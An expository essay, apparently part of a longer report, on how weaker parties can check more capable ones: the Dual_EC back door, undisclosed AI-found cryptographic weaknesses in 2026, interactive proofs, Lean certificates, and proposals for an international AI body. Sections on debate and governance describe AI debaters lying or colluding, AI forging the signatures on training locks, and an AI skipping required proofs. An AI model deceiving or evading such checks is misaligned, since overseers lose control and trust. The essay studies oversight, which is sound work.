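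This should have been enough to get rid of the generator, which was also much slower than the alternatives. The designers could have removed the doubt by choosing both points with a public random procedure. But NIST did not advise against using the generator for another six years, and the company RSA Security, which had made it the default in one of its products in 2004, kept it as the default until 2013.

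In September 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. A budget document described a programme to influence encryption standards and insert weaknesses into commercial products. The New York Times reported that the documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft researchers had found. Nobody has published e, so the case is circumstantial, but most cryptographers found it persuasive. NIST advised against using the generator within days and later removed it from the standard. In 2014, a panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

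The NSA suffered mainly a loss of trust. In the deterrence formula, it had at least seven years of possible gain, and L was small. The weakness also harmed others. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that in 2012 someone had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of the generator with a different one. Whoever did this could probably decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers, using a design that the NSA had promoted.

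The checks that settled these questions were unplanned. Biham and Shamir happened to rediscover a method that IBM and the NSA already knew, and Snowden leaked documents illegally. Open specifications were the only means of checking that governments had deliberately provided. They let outsiders see, within about a year of each standard's publication, that the DES key was too short and that the random number generator could have a back door.

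### Undisclosed findings in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the notice, which cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

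By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). Anthropic reportedly paused in October and Google in November. The joint statement does not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

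The Reuters sources also said the NSA was considering rules for future work. Researchers in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and the agency would get a "first look" at significant findings. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The idea has a precedent from 1981, when a study group of academics recommended that cryptographers show their papers to the NSA before publication, but that review was to be voluntary, and the cryptographers had made their discoveries on their own.

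Seeing a weakness first would let the NSA warn the public sooner, but it would also let the agency exploit the weakness before anyone repaired it. In the 1970s the agency knew about differential cryptanalysis before the public did and kept quiet. Its silence didn't harm DES users because the cipher's substitution tables already resisted the attack. This time the weakness is in ciphers people are using, so silence could harm them.

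Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about it. Only people with access to classified information could say. If the agency did know, it let the public rely on weak ciphers, and the AI companies have now served as an independent check on the agency, much as Biham and Shamir did. But the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when, so the public has learned much less from them than it did from Biham and Shamir.

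### Who can judge how serious it is

The people who know the details are, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. NIST's statement of 3 December also names no algorithm, and its expression of confidence seems to concern other research that Anthropic had already published. Outsiders have had to work from hints, most of which Soghoian and Tsai have collected:

| Who | What they said | Basis |
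|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | It is "a big deal"; assume that RSA and elliptic-curve ciphers are affected | A briefing whose details he could not yet share |
| British cybersecurity officials | An undisclosed discovery exists, but there is no immediate threat | Official confirmation without details |
| Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software | 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought | Which algorithms the NSA's guidance singles out |
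| Bruce Schneier, a security expert | P-256, a common elliptic curve, is "broken" in the cryptographers' sense | A source he considers reliable |
| Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA | People are reading too much into the notices | None given |

RSA and elliptic curves let computers with no prior contact agree on a key or check each other's signatures. They protect web traffic, and some proposed checks on AI chips would rely on such signatures. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum attack would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had also made great progress, and the notice did not mention any.

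The NSA supplied the constants that define P-256 in the 1990s and never fully explained them, so some cryptographers have long distrusted that curve. But Valsorda's list of curves that may be weak also includes Curve25519, which an academic designed independently and whose constants have a public explanation. If both are weak, the cause is more likely to be in the mathematics they share than in something planted. The companies also say the cause is in the shared mathematics.

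Cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack takes clearly fewer steps than its designers promised, so the term doesn't indicate how serious the attack is. The best public attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a new one takes 2^100 and that an attacker has machines that perform a billion billion steps per second. The attack would still take about 40,000 years. If it took 2^80 steps, it would take two weeks. Both attacks would count as a break, but an outsider who knew the exponent could work out how long each would take with the same arithmetic that Diffie and Hellman used in 1977. The companies have not published the exponent.

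*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would fit both Schneier's "broken" and the official position that there is no immediate threat, but the report gives no figure for the computing power needed.

Outside experts can do much better when they get the mathematics, even if they don't own the AI model that produced it. On 16 November Anthropic shared a different set of AI-made results, about the lattice problems on which several post-quantum standards rest, with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers, most of them at universities. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the main result was a quantum attack needing vastly more computation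 than the best known attacks on the current standards, which are themselves far from practical. The attack matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly than anyone expected as the ciphers get larger, and CIRG expects others to improve it.

Anthropic had also been open in July, when it published two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES. Neither affected any system in use, which made publishing much safer. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was very easy to verify, because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone could check that it recovered the key. The AES attack only made a search somewhat faster, and experts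 had to examine the argument to verify it.

The companies could use Green's first kind of test without revealing their method. Outsiders could generate a new elliptic-curve key, publish the public half, and ask a company to recover the secret half. Success would prove that the company can break such keys in practice. If the attack still takes too much computation at full size, running it on a series of smaller curves would give some idea of how the computation grows with size. A successful test would also confirm to foreign governments that the attack works, and they might then try harder to find it.

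Without such a test, outsiders can watch what the informed companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum ciphers by the first half of 2027, a change they had planned to make over several years. Companies rarely bring forward expensive work for show, so the earlier date suggests they take the findings seriously. It is weaker evidence of how large the weakness is, because quantum computers were already a reason to move.

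People can judge the official advice without knowing the secret. Cryptographers have studied the post-quantum standards in public for years, and CIRG recommends continuing the transition. It also encourages hybrids, which combine ciphers based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break all of them. A company that distrusts the NSA can therefore follow the official advice and keep an older cipher running alongside the new one.

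### Whether to stop looking

Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few AI companies. The article states that she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cites her in support of testing, although Reuters' sources say that both companies had stopped testing.

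Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide that such choices were its to make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, agrees that the government should decide and rejects the claim that nobody can restrict mathematics. But he expects a pause to gain only a few months to a year or two, because general AI models keep improving and make code-breaking easier even if nobody works on it directly. During the pause, defenders would not know which ciphers will fail next.

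The value of the secrecy depends on how soon others catch up. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, while Mowshowitz guesses about 12 months. If Anthropic had its findings by October, when its pause reportedly began, a rival 90 days behind could have them in January, before the two companies finish replacing their ciphers. A rival 12 months behind would be too late to attack those companies, but many slower organisations would still be exposed. Even a 12-month lead would not protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, and the NSA says they are collecting such messages to decrypt later.

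Others would thus rediscover the weakness in much less than the sixteen years it took with DES, but a foreign intelligence service that found it would probably not publish it. Academic cryptographers would publish it, but the proposed rules could make that harder. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, and they would then no longer be allowed to read it.

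## Mathematical proofs that a weaker party can check

A company can prove that it can break a cipher, without revealing its method, by recovering a secret key that somebody else generated. Computer scientists have studied such tests in general since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a weak "verifier" questions a much stronger "prover" that may be lying. The verifier corresponds to the checker and the prover to the holder, and the verifier can check some claims despite being much weaker.

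### Catching a liar with coin flips

A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if rearranging the dots of one gives the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover only has to show the rearrangement. Proving that they are not is harder, because every possible rearrangement has to fail, and 30 dots can be rearranged in about 2.7 × 10^32 ways. Clever programs avoid trying them all, but this example assumes the verifier has no such program.

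Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for the verifier to check the claim anyway:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the dots of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph the verifier picked.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so a lying prover can only guess. It passes each round with probability 1/2, and all 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, less than one in a million. A prover that passes all 20 therefore convinces the verifier that the graphs differ, even though the verifier cannot tell them apart by itself.

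The test works only if the prover cannot predict the coin flips. A verifier that took its random numbers from a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG would have no protection against a prover who knew the generator's back door. The neutron test for warheads likewise depends on the inspector's random choices.

### How far this goes

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems on which a prover can convince a verifier that has random numbers and a reasonable amount of time. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) The theorem states that the two sets are the same. For example, a prover could convince someone with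 a laptop that White can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, even on a board so large that working through every possible game would take longer than the sun will last.

The main technique turns a question of logic into one about a polynomial. For example, the formula "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false in x and y as well. Its values for the four combinations of x and y add up to 3, so there are three ways to make the formula true. Suppose a lying prover claims there are four.

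1. The verifier asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, written as a formula in x. The right answer is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The liar needs them to add up to 4, so it sends 2x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The liar's formula gives 11, while the right one gives 6. The liar now has to defend 11 as the sum over y when x is 5.
3. With x = 5, the polynomial is 5 − 4y, whose two values add up to 6. The liar sends 5 + y, whose values add up to 11.
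4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3. The liar's formula gives 8. The verifier puts x = 5 and y = 3 into the original polynomial, gets −7, and rejects the claim.

This liar escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick 0 in one of the two rounds. If the verifier chooses among a million numbers, the chance is about two in a million. Counting by hand would be easier with two variables, but 100 variables have about 10^30 combinations, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds.

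The honest prover in the theorem may need far more computing power than any AI company will ever own. The theorem therefore describes what a checker could be convinced of, but doesn't show that existing holders can prove it.

The verifier also needs to know the rules of the computation. Quantum computers can only solve problems that are in PSPACE, so in principle a prover can convince an ordinary verifier that their answers are correct. But Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that Adam Bouland and colleagues have shown this can fail when the computers can consult an "oracle", a sealed box that answers questions without revealing how. The polynomial technique needs a computation written out in steps, which an oracle does not provide. Outsiders who can only send questions to an AI model are in a somewhat similar position.

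### Provers that can break codes

The two tests above work against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, but many of the methods engineers use do not. In a typical one, the prover writes out a long proof and publishes a short fingerprint of it, and the verifier then asks to see a few randomly chosen places, which takes very little work. But a prover that can produce two different texts with the same fingerprint can decide what the proof contains after learning which places the verifier wants to see. Cryptographers call such methods "arguments" because they work only if the prover cannot break certain cryptography.

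Arguments are less reliable when the prover is an AI company, because the company may be able to break the cryptography they rely on. By December 2026, two AI companies had found undisclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Some of the shortest arguments rely on elliptic curves, which several experts suspect are affected. A checker who expects the holder to be the better code-breaker should prefer tests that hold against any prover, even if they are slower, or at least arguments based on cryptography that many outsiders have tried and failed to break.

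### Proofs that a computer checks

A certificate can also be a single file that anyone can check without a conversation. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can test every step. The check requires no mathematical insight and works the same way whether the proof comes from a brilliant AI or a student. These proofs can be enormous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove a theorem whose first published proof had taken experts months to verify on paper.

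In the autumn of 2026, AI systems used Lean for results that no human had found. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, any method that solves 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst cases, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. Roughly speaking, each extra variable would multiply the work by a fixed factor.

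On 26 October OpenAI released an algorithm that breaks this rule. Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the algorithm's main running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n). As n grows, the factor by which each extra variable multiplies the running time approaches one. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis had been refuted. There was a Lean proof, Anthropic had published another refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already written simpler proofs.

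Someone who wants to check such a result with Lean has to run the program, which also lists any assumptions the proof relies on. They also have to read the statement, because Lean only confirms that the proof establishes what the file states. If a file defined "one step" so loosely that a whole exhaustive search counted as a single step, it could contain a valid but worthless proof that 3-SAT is easy.

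Within a day, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien had checked OpenAI's Lean statement, without judging the proof. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a bound slightly weaker than the paper's but still enough to refute the hypothesis.

He also worked out that on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, the version with the best bound tries every combination. The OpenAI paper does not mention this. The refutation is correct, but it will not speed up any computer. Nobody could have learned this from a certificate for the theorem, because the theorem only covers what happens as n grows without limit.

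Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) raises a related complaint. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed version. The headline exaggerates the problem, because Lean is an ordinary program, not a copy of Claude. But readers who want to know whether the printed proof matches the Lean proof must trust the models or compare the two themselves.

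Writing a formal proof can be laborious even when the claim is obvious. *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of showing that a computer can combine a few simple operations in a reasonable time. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention when he presented the proof on his blog, but found it very complicated to formalise. This is convenient for an outside check, because most of the work falls on the prover, who has the AI.

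### Checked but not understood

In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on an early handwritten proof of a result called the switching lemma, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser then asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing."

AI has made this experience common. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is labelled "Human understanding: some parts" on the site that hosts it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

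STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rewrote its rules for 2027 because of this. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, authors can now solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and would then be unable to answer basic questions after their talks. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the paper. Authors may submit at most five papers, and must do so publicly and under their own names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, shows 1,665.

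Universities face the same problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) relays a proposal from a group of theory faculty to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them, for instance in a blackboard talk. Fortnow expects written disclosures of AI use to become less reliable once hiring depends on them. An oral examination resembles an interactive proof in that the examiner asks questions the candidate cannot predict, but nobody can calculate a bluffer's chance of passing.

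A valid certificate is enough for a checker to confirm that a holder has kept a precisely written condition, even if the checker doesn't understand the proof. But if something goes wrong and the checker has to write a better condition, the checker needs to know why the old one failed.

### Claims without a formal statement

Outsiders would most like an AI company to prove that its model is safe to deploy, but nobody knows how to state that claim in a formal language such as Lean. The statement would have to define harm and cover every user, every request and all the other software the model might control. Engineers can prove narrow properties. For some small neural networks, they have proved that changing an input slightly, within a given range, does not alter the output. Someone could also prove that a model never prints a poison recipe in one particular wording, but that would be of little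 use to the public, because the model might still print the recipe in French or one ingredient at a time.

Whoever chooses the narrow properties to prove also needs to know what can go wrong, because an outsider who has never heard of a danger will not ask for a proof that it is absent. The American consultants of 1946 could write a rule about thorium because they knew a secret about it.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method for checking claims like these. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which one wins. Developers train both systems to win. They hope that when the systems are equally skilled, the honest one has the advantage because it can point out the other's lies.

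Suppose two accountants disagree about the total of a ledger with a million entries, and the judge can read only one entry. Each accountant states a total for each half of the ledger. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. They split that half the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single entry, which the judge looks up. As in the polynomial test, a lie about the whole leads to a lie about something small enough to check. In theory, with perfect play, debate lets a weak judge settle any problem in PSPACE. An interactive proof does the same with only one prover, so debate is mainly interesting for questions that nobody can turn into polynomials.

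Those are also the questions where debate's assumptions are hardest to meet. The judge has to get the last small step right, and the two systems must not collude, which is a real worry if both are copies of the same model. The dispute must also break down into steps. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can offer a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to identify a step to object to. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that this helps against such arguments, but only when small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion much.

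Experiments partly support debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges answered 88% of questions correctly about a story that only the AI debaters could read, against 60% without the debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. In these tests the debaters knew more than the judge but were not necessarily cleverer, and they could settle many disputes by quoting the story. The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on tasks with no hidden text, where the judge was a weaker model than the debaters. On those tasks, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. A checker who cannot build the technology often both knows less and is less capable, and debate has not yet been shown to overcome the gap in capability. All these models were also much weaker than those of 2026, which may be better at both detecting lies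 and lying.

### Can AI help to judge safety research?

Outsiders might also ask an AI model to judge a safety plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was confident and scored one at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the higher-scoring one.

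The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

Even the 60% may overstate the models' ability. Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would get at least 55 right about 4% of the time, and at least one of ten such guessers would do so about a third of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Two months after Baig and colleagues published these results, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a task where a program could check whether they had succeeded.

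The test has its own weaknesses. A commenter discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The labels are also opinions, because nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

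The human results may matter more to an outside checker. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion, together with keeping only confident judgements, raised this to 68%. This somewhat supports the idea behind debate, but also suggests that a panel of experts would often disagree about whether a company's safety plan is good.

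### Must the checker have a comparable mind?

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To test this assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution. It has a limited mandate that people can revoke, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost finds that this arrangement fails four of six requirements in ways that better technology alone would not fix. The table lists Rost's findings alongside an assessment of what certificates could add.

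| Requirement | Rost's finding when the gap is radical | What certificates could add |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can follow the reasons for decisions | Fails; needs new political theory | Little, since a proof can be valid and incomprehensible |
| Accountability: the system answers for its actions and faces consequences | Depends on technical progress | A lot, for claims with a formal statement |
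| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress | Some, such as proofs about the software in a shutdown switch |
| Non-domination: people can contest its decisions | Fails; needs new political theory | Some, if people control what it needs in order to act |
| Subsidiarity: it stays within its mandate | Fails; better institutions might help | Some, where the mandate has exact limits |
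| Resilience: society copes if it breaks down | Fails; better institutions might help | Almost nothing |

Rost also argues that checks which are separate today would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint another. If nobody can evaluate the institution's work, the explanations, the questioning and the threat of dismissal all become ineffective.

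The interactive proof results show that this argument is too general. A verifier can evaluate claims by a prover with unlimited computing power, so evaluation does not always need comparable minds. Rost's argument is stronger for decisions such as how to respond to a financial crisis, where nobody can formally define success.

Suppose a law let an AI system change a power grid's settings only if it supplied a proof that voltages would stay within set limits. The grid's operators could run the proof checker and refuse any change without a valid proof, which would give them power over decisions they could not have worked out themselves. This would improve accountability. It would also improve non-domination as long as the operators controlled the switches, because an AI that controlled them could skip the proof. It would do much less for legitimacy, because a proof millions of lines long would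 not help people understand why their district had lost power.

Rost's standard is also very strict. An arrangement fails it by missing any one of the six requirements, and Rost grants that existing institutions do not fully meet all six. So failing four of them does not show that such a system would be worse than the institutions people already accept.

Certificates can also make separate checks fail together. If ten agencies test the grid proofs against the same mathematical model and the model leaves out some kind of storm damage, all ten will approve the same dangerous change. Several teams could write the model independently and compare their versions, but they would need people who know how power grids fail.

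## Proposals for a single international body to build advanced AI

Several researchers have revived the 1946 idea of an international authority and applied it to AI. One body would build the most capable systems, and governments would stop anyone else from building them. A government that joined would give up its own chance to build such systems, so it would want to know who could stop the body if the body broke its rules.

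### Four ways to control a dangerous technology

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares four arrangements that might still work when governments want a technology for their armed forces.

| Arrangement | Who has the technology | What others have to watch | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | A few great powers, with norms for its use | Transfers to other countries | The Non-Proliferation Treaty |
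| Verified limits | Any country or company, up to a cap | Work inside every country, great powers included | None that restrained great powers |
| International monopoly | One international body | Attempts to build it elsewhere | The failed atomic plan of 1946 |
| Hegemony | Whoever gets far enough ahead | No agreed checks | The brief American monopoly on the atomic bomb |

They think it is too soon to say which of the first three is most feasible, but they want governments to consider a monopoly again, mainly because it would need less intrusive monitoring than limits on everyone. If countries may keep large computing centres but not train AI beyond a cap, inspectors have to find out what each centre is doing. If only the international body may own such centres, inspectors just have to look for illegal ones, as they would have looked for illegal uranium mines under the 1946 plan.

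This saving comes from taking the chips away, but most countries want them for running AI models as well as training new ones. If a monopoly left the chips in place, inspectors would still have to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Emery-Xu and colleagues also concede that a monopoly on the most advanced AI would not be enough if less advanced AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In that case, governments would still need some form of worldwide verification. Somebody would also have to monitor the monopoly itself, a job that a complete ban does not create.

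The body might instead discourage rivals by being too far ahead to catch. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States and the European Union could build such a lead together, and that it would require much less monitoring. But a lead that stops other countries from competing also leaves them less able to resist. The lead may not last, either. In computer vision, the computing needed to train a model of a given quality has halved about every six months. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about ten in five years.

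The case against verified limits is mostly historical. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of great powers accepting such limits on the development of a powerful weapon that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention does not qualify, because its strongest members had nuclear weapons as a substitute. It also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans deploying nuclear weapons in space but not developing them, and neither superpower then considered deploying them there very useful. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look viable.

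This is good evidence that verified limits would be hard to negotiate, but it counts against a monopoly at least as much. A great power that accepts a cap can keep everything below it, while a monopoly would require that power to hand over its most advanced work. No great power has done that with an important weapon either.

### Keys and missiles

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that one way for major powers to keep control of the monopoly is to require digital "keys" from several governments for training runs, much as launching a nuclear weapon often takes two people. They think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own.

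A government can refuse to use its key without any technical skill, but it needs a great deal of skill to choose which training runs to refuse. Suppose the body proposes ten runs, two of them dangerous. A government that cannot tell them apart and refuses half at random will on average let through four safe runs and one dangerous one. That halves the number of dangerous runs, but one in five of the runs that go ahead is dangerous, the same share as before. A government with good experts might refuse 90% of the dangerous runs and only 10% of the safe ones, so that about one in 37 of the runs that go ahead would be dangerous.

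The government also has to trust the lock. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that rivals will trust such a device only if they can examine how it works, and that this knowledge also helps anyone who wants to tamper with it. Such keys would probably rely on cryptographic signatures, which a body with the world's best AI might learn to forge. Even a perfect lock on training does not restrict a model that the body has already trained.

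The other suggestion is to put the body's data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. The attacker would need to know where the data centres are, but would not need to understand AI. A strike would also be fast, leaving nearly all of the breakout time for detecting the violation. But someone would still have to detect it and judge it serious enough to justify an attack. A strike would destroy the chips, but a copy of the trained model could survive on storage drives in another country.

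The threat to bomb the data centres would also weaken as the body succeeded, since bombing them would also shut down any of the attacker's own hospitals and factories that had come to depend on the body's AI. Taiwan already illustrates the problem. It makes a very large share of the most advanced chips and is highly vulnerable to the leading powers, but a power that bombed its chip factories would lose its own supply.

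Only a few countries could carry out such a strike, and they could also threaten one to get their way on other matters. A country without long-range weapons would have to persuade one of those countries to act.

### A consortium and an alliance

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making one body, MAGIC, the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI models above a set amount of computing, with a suggested limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. Member states would make cloud computing companies block larger jobs, and would restrict the sale of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The proposal sets aside whether governments would agree to this.

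MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them "provably safe". It would move on to stronger models only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The proposal names no outside body to decide whether MAGIC has met this demanding condition. Without a formal definition of a safe model, MAGIC's own scientists would in practice decide what counted as "provably safe".

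The security rules would make outside checks harder still. MAGIC's computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements, even if they did so to tell a member government that MAGIC was breaking its own rules. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. There is good reason to do so, since a method for making small models safer might also make large ones more powerful. The 1946 plan, by contrast, promised that governments would know the science.

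Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The project hid its purpose from the American public much better than from the Soviet Union, which had several spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. If MAGIC's secrecy worked the same way, it would keep out the public and most member states, but perhaps not a determined intelligence service.

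*Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" and says innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had found it safe and beneficial. The leaders would need expert advice, but MAGIC would aim to hire the best experts in the world. Member states would have to keep some of them as advisers, who would gradually fall behind because they could not work on the most advanced models.

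*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a less universal project, in which the United States would build frontier models with allied democracies and private companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get some access to the technology. The project would not need a ban on competitors. Chip makers would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them to nobody else until the next generation was ready. Perhaps four leading projects would then merge into one.

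Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions. Allies would have no formal vote, but they could complain or leave. Leaving would hurt the project, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chips require, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips themselves. The allies could threaten to leave without understanding the models. The effect of leaving would be slow, since chips already in American data centres would keep running, but the project would need a new generation of chips every year or two. East Asian allies also depend on the United States for their defence against China, so they might not dare to leave.

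Britain and Canada were junior partners in the Manhattan Project, contributing research and scientists. After the war, when the United States no longer needed their help, it denied them access to the bomb. A project that built a superhuman AI might likewise no longer need chips from its allies.

Belfield would exclude China from the project because he considers the risk of espionage too high. China might still receive edited safety assessments and perhaps even send inspectors. Belfield also argues that a joint project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because Washington would find it hard to plan a surprise attack without allies and companies noticing. This seems plausible for preparations for an attack, but less reassuring for a system already running, since the data centres would be in the United States under American guard.

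Belfield ranks the alliance above a private or purely national project for legitimacy, safety and low risk of misuse, but last for feasibility. The ranking does not include a body that has China as a member, or the option of building nothing.

### A ban enforced by two powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, prefers that no one build it for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty drafted for MIRI that would bar everyone from developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The ban, which might last for decades, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit suggested for MAGIC and about a twentieth of what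 OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need permission, and smaller ones would not. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to build a superintelligence. Like the 1946 rule on mines, this presumption means inspectors don't need to work out what the developer intended.

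A ban also lengthens breakout time, because a cheater would first have to train a dangerous AI, whereas a monopoly would already have one. The largest group of chips that the draft allows outside monitored sites would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and nearly two years to reach the limit. A government that seized a large data centre on its own territory could reach it much faster. Scher and colleagues considered scrapping the chips as well, which might have lengthened breakout time to a decade or more, but they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI.

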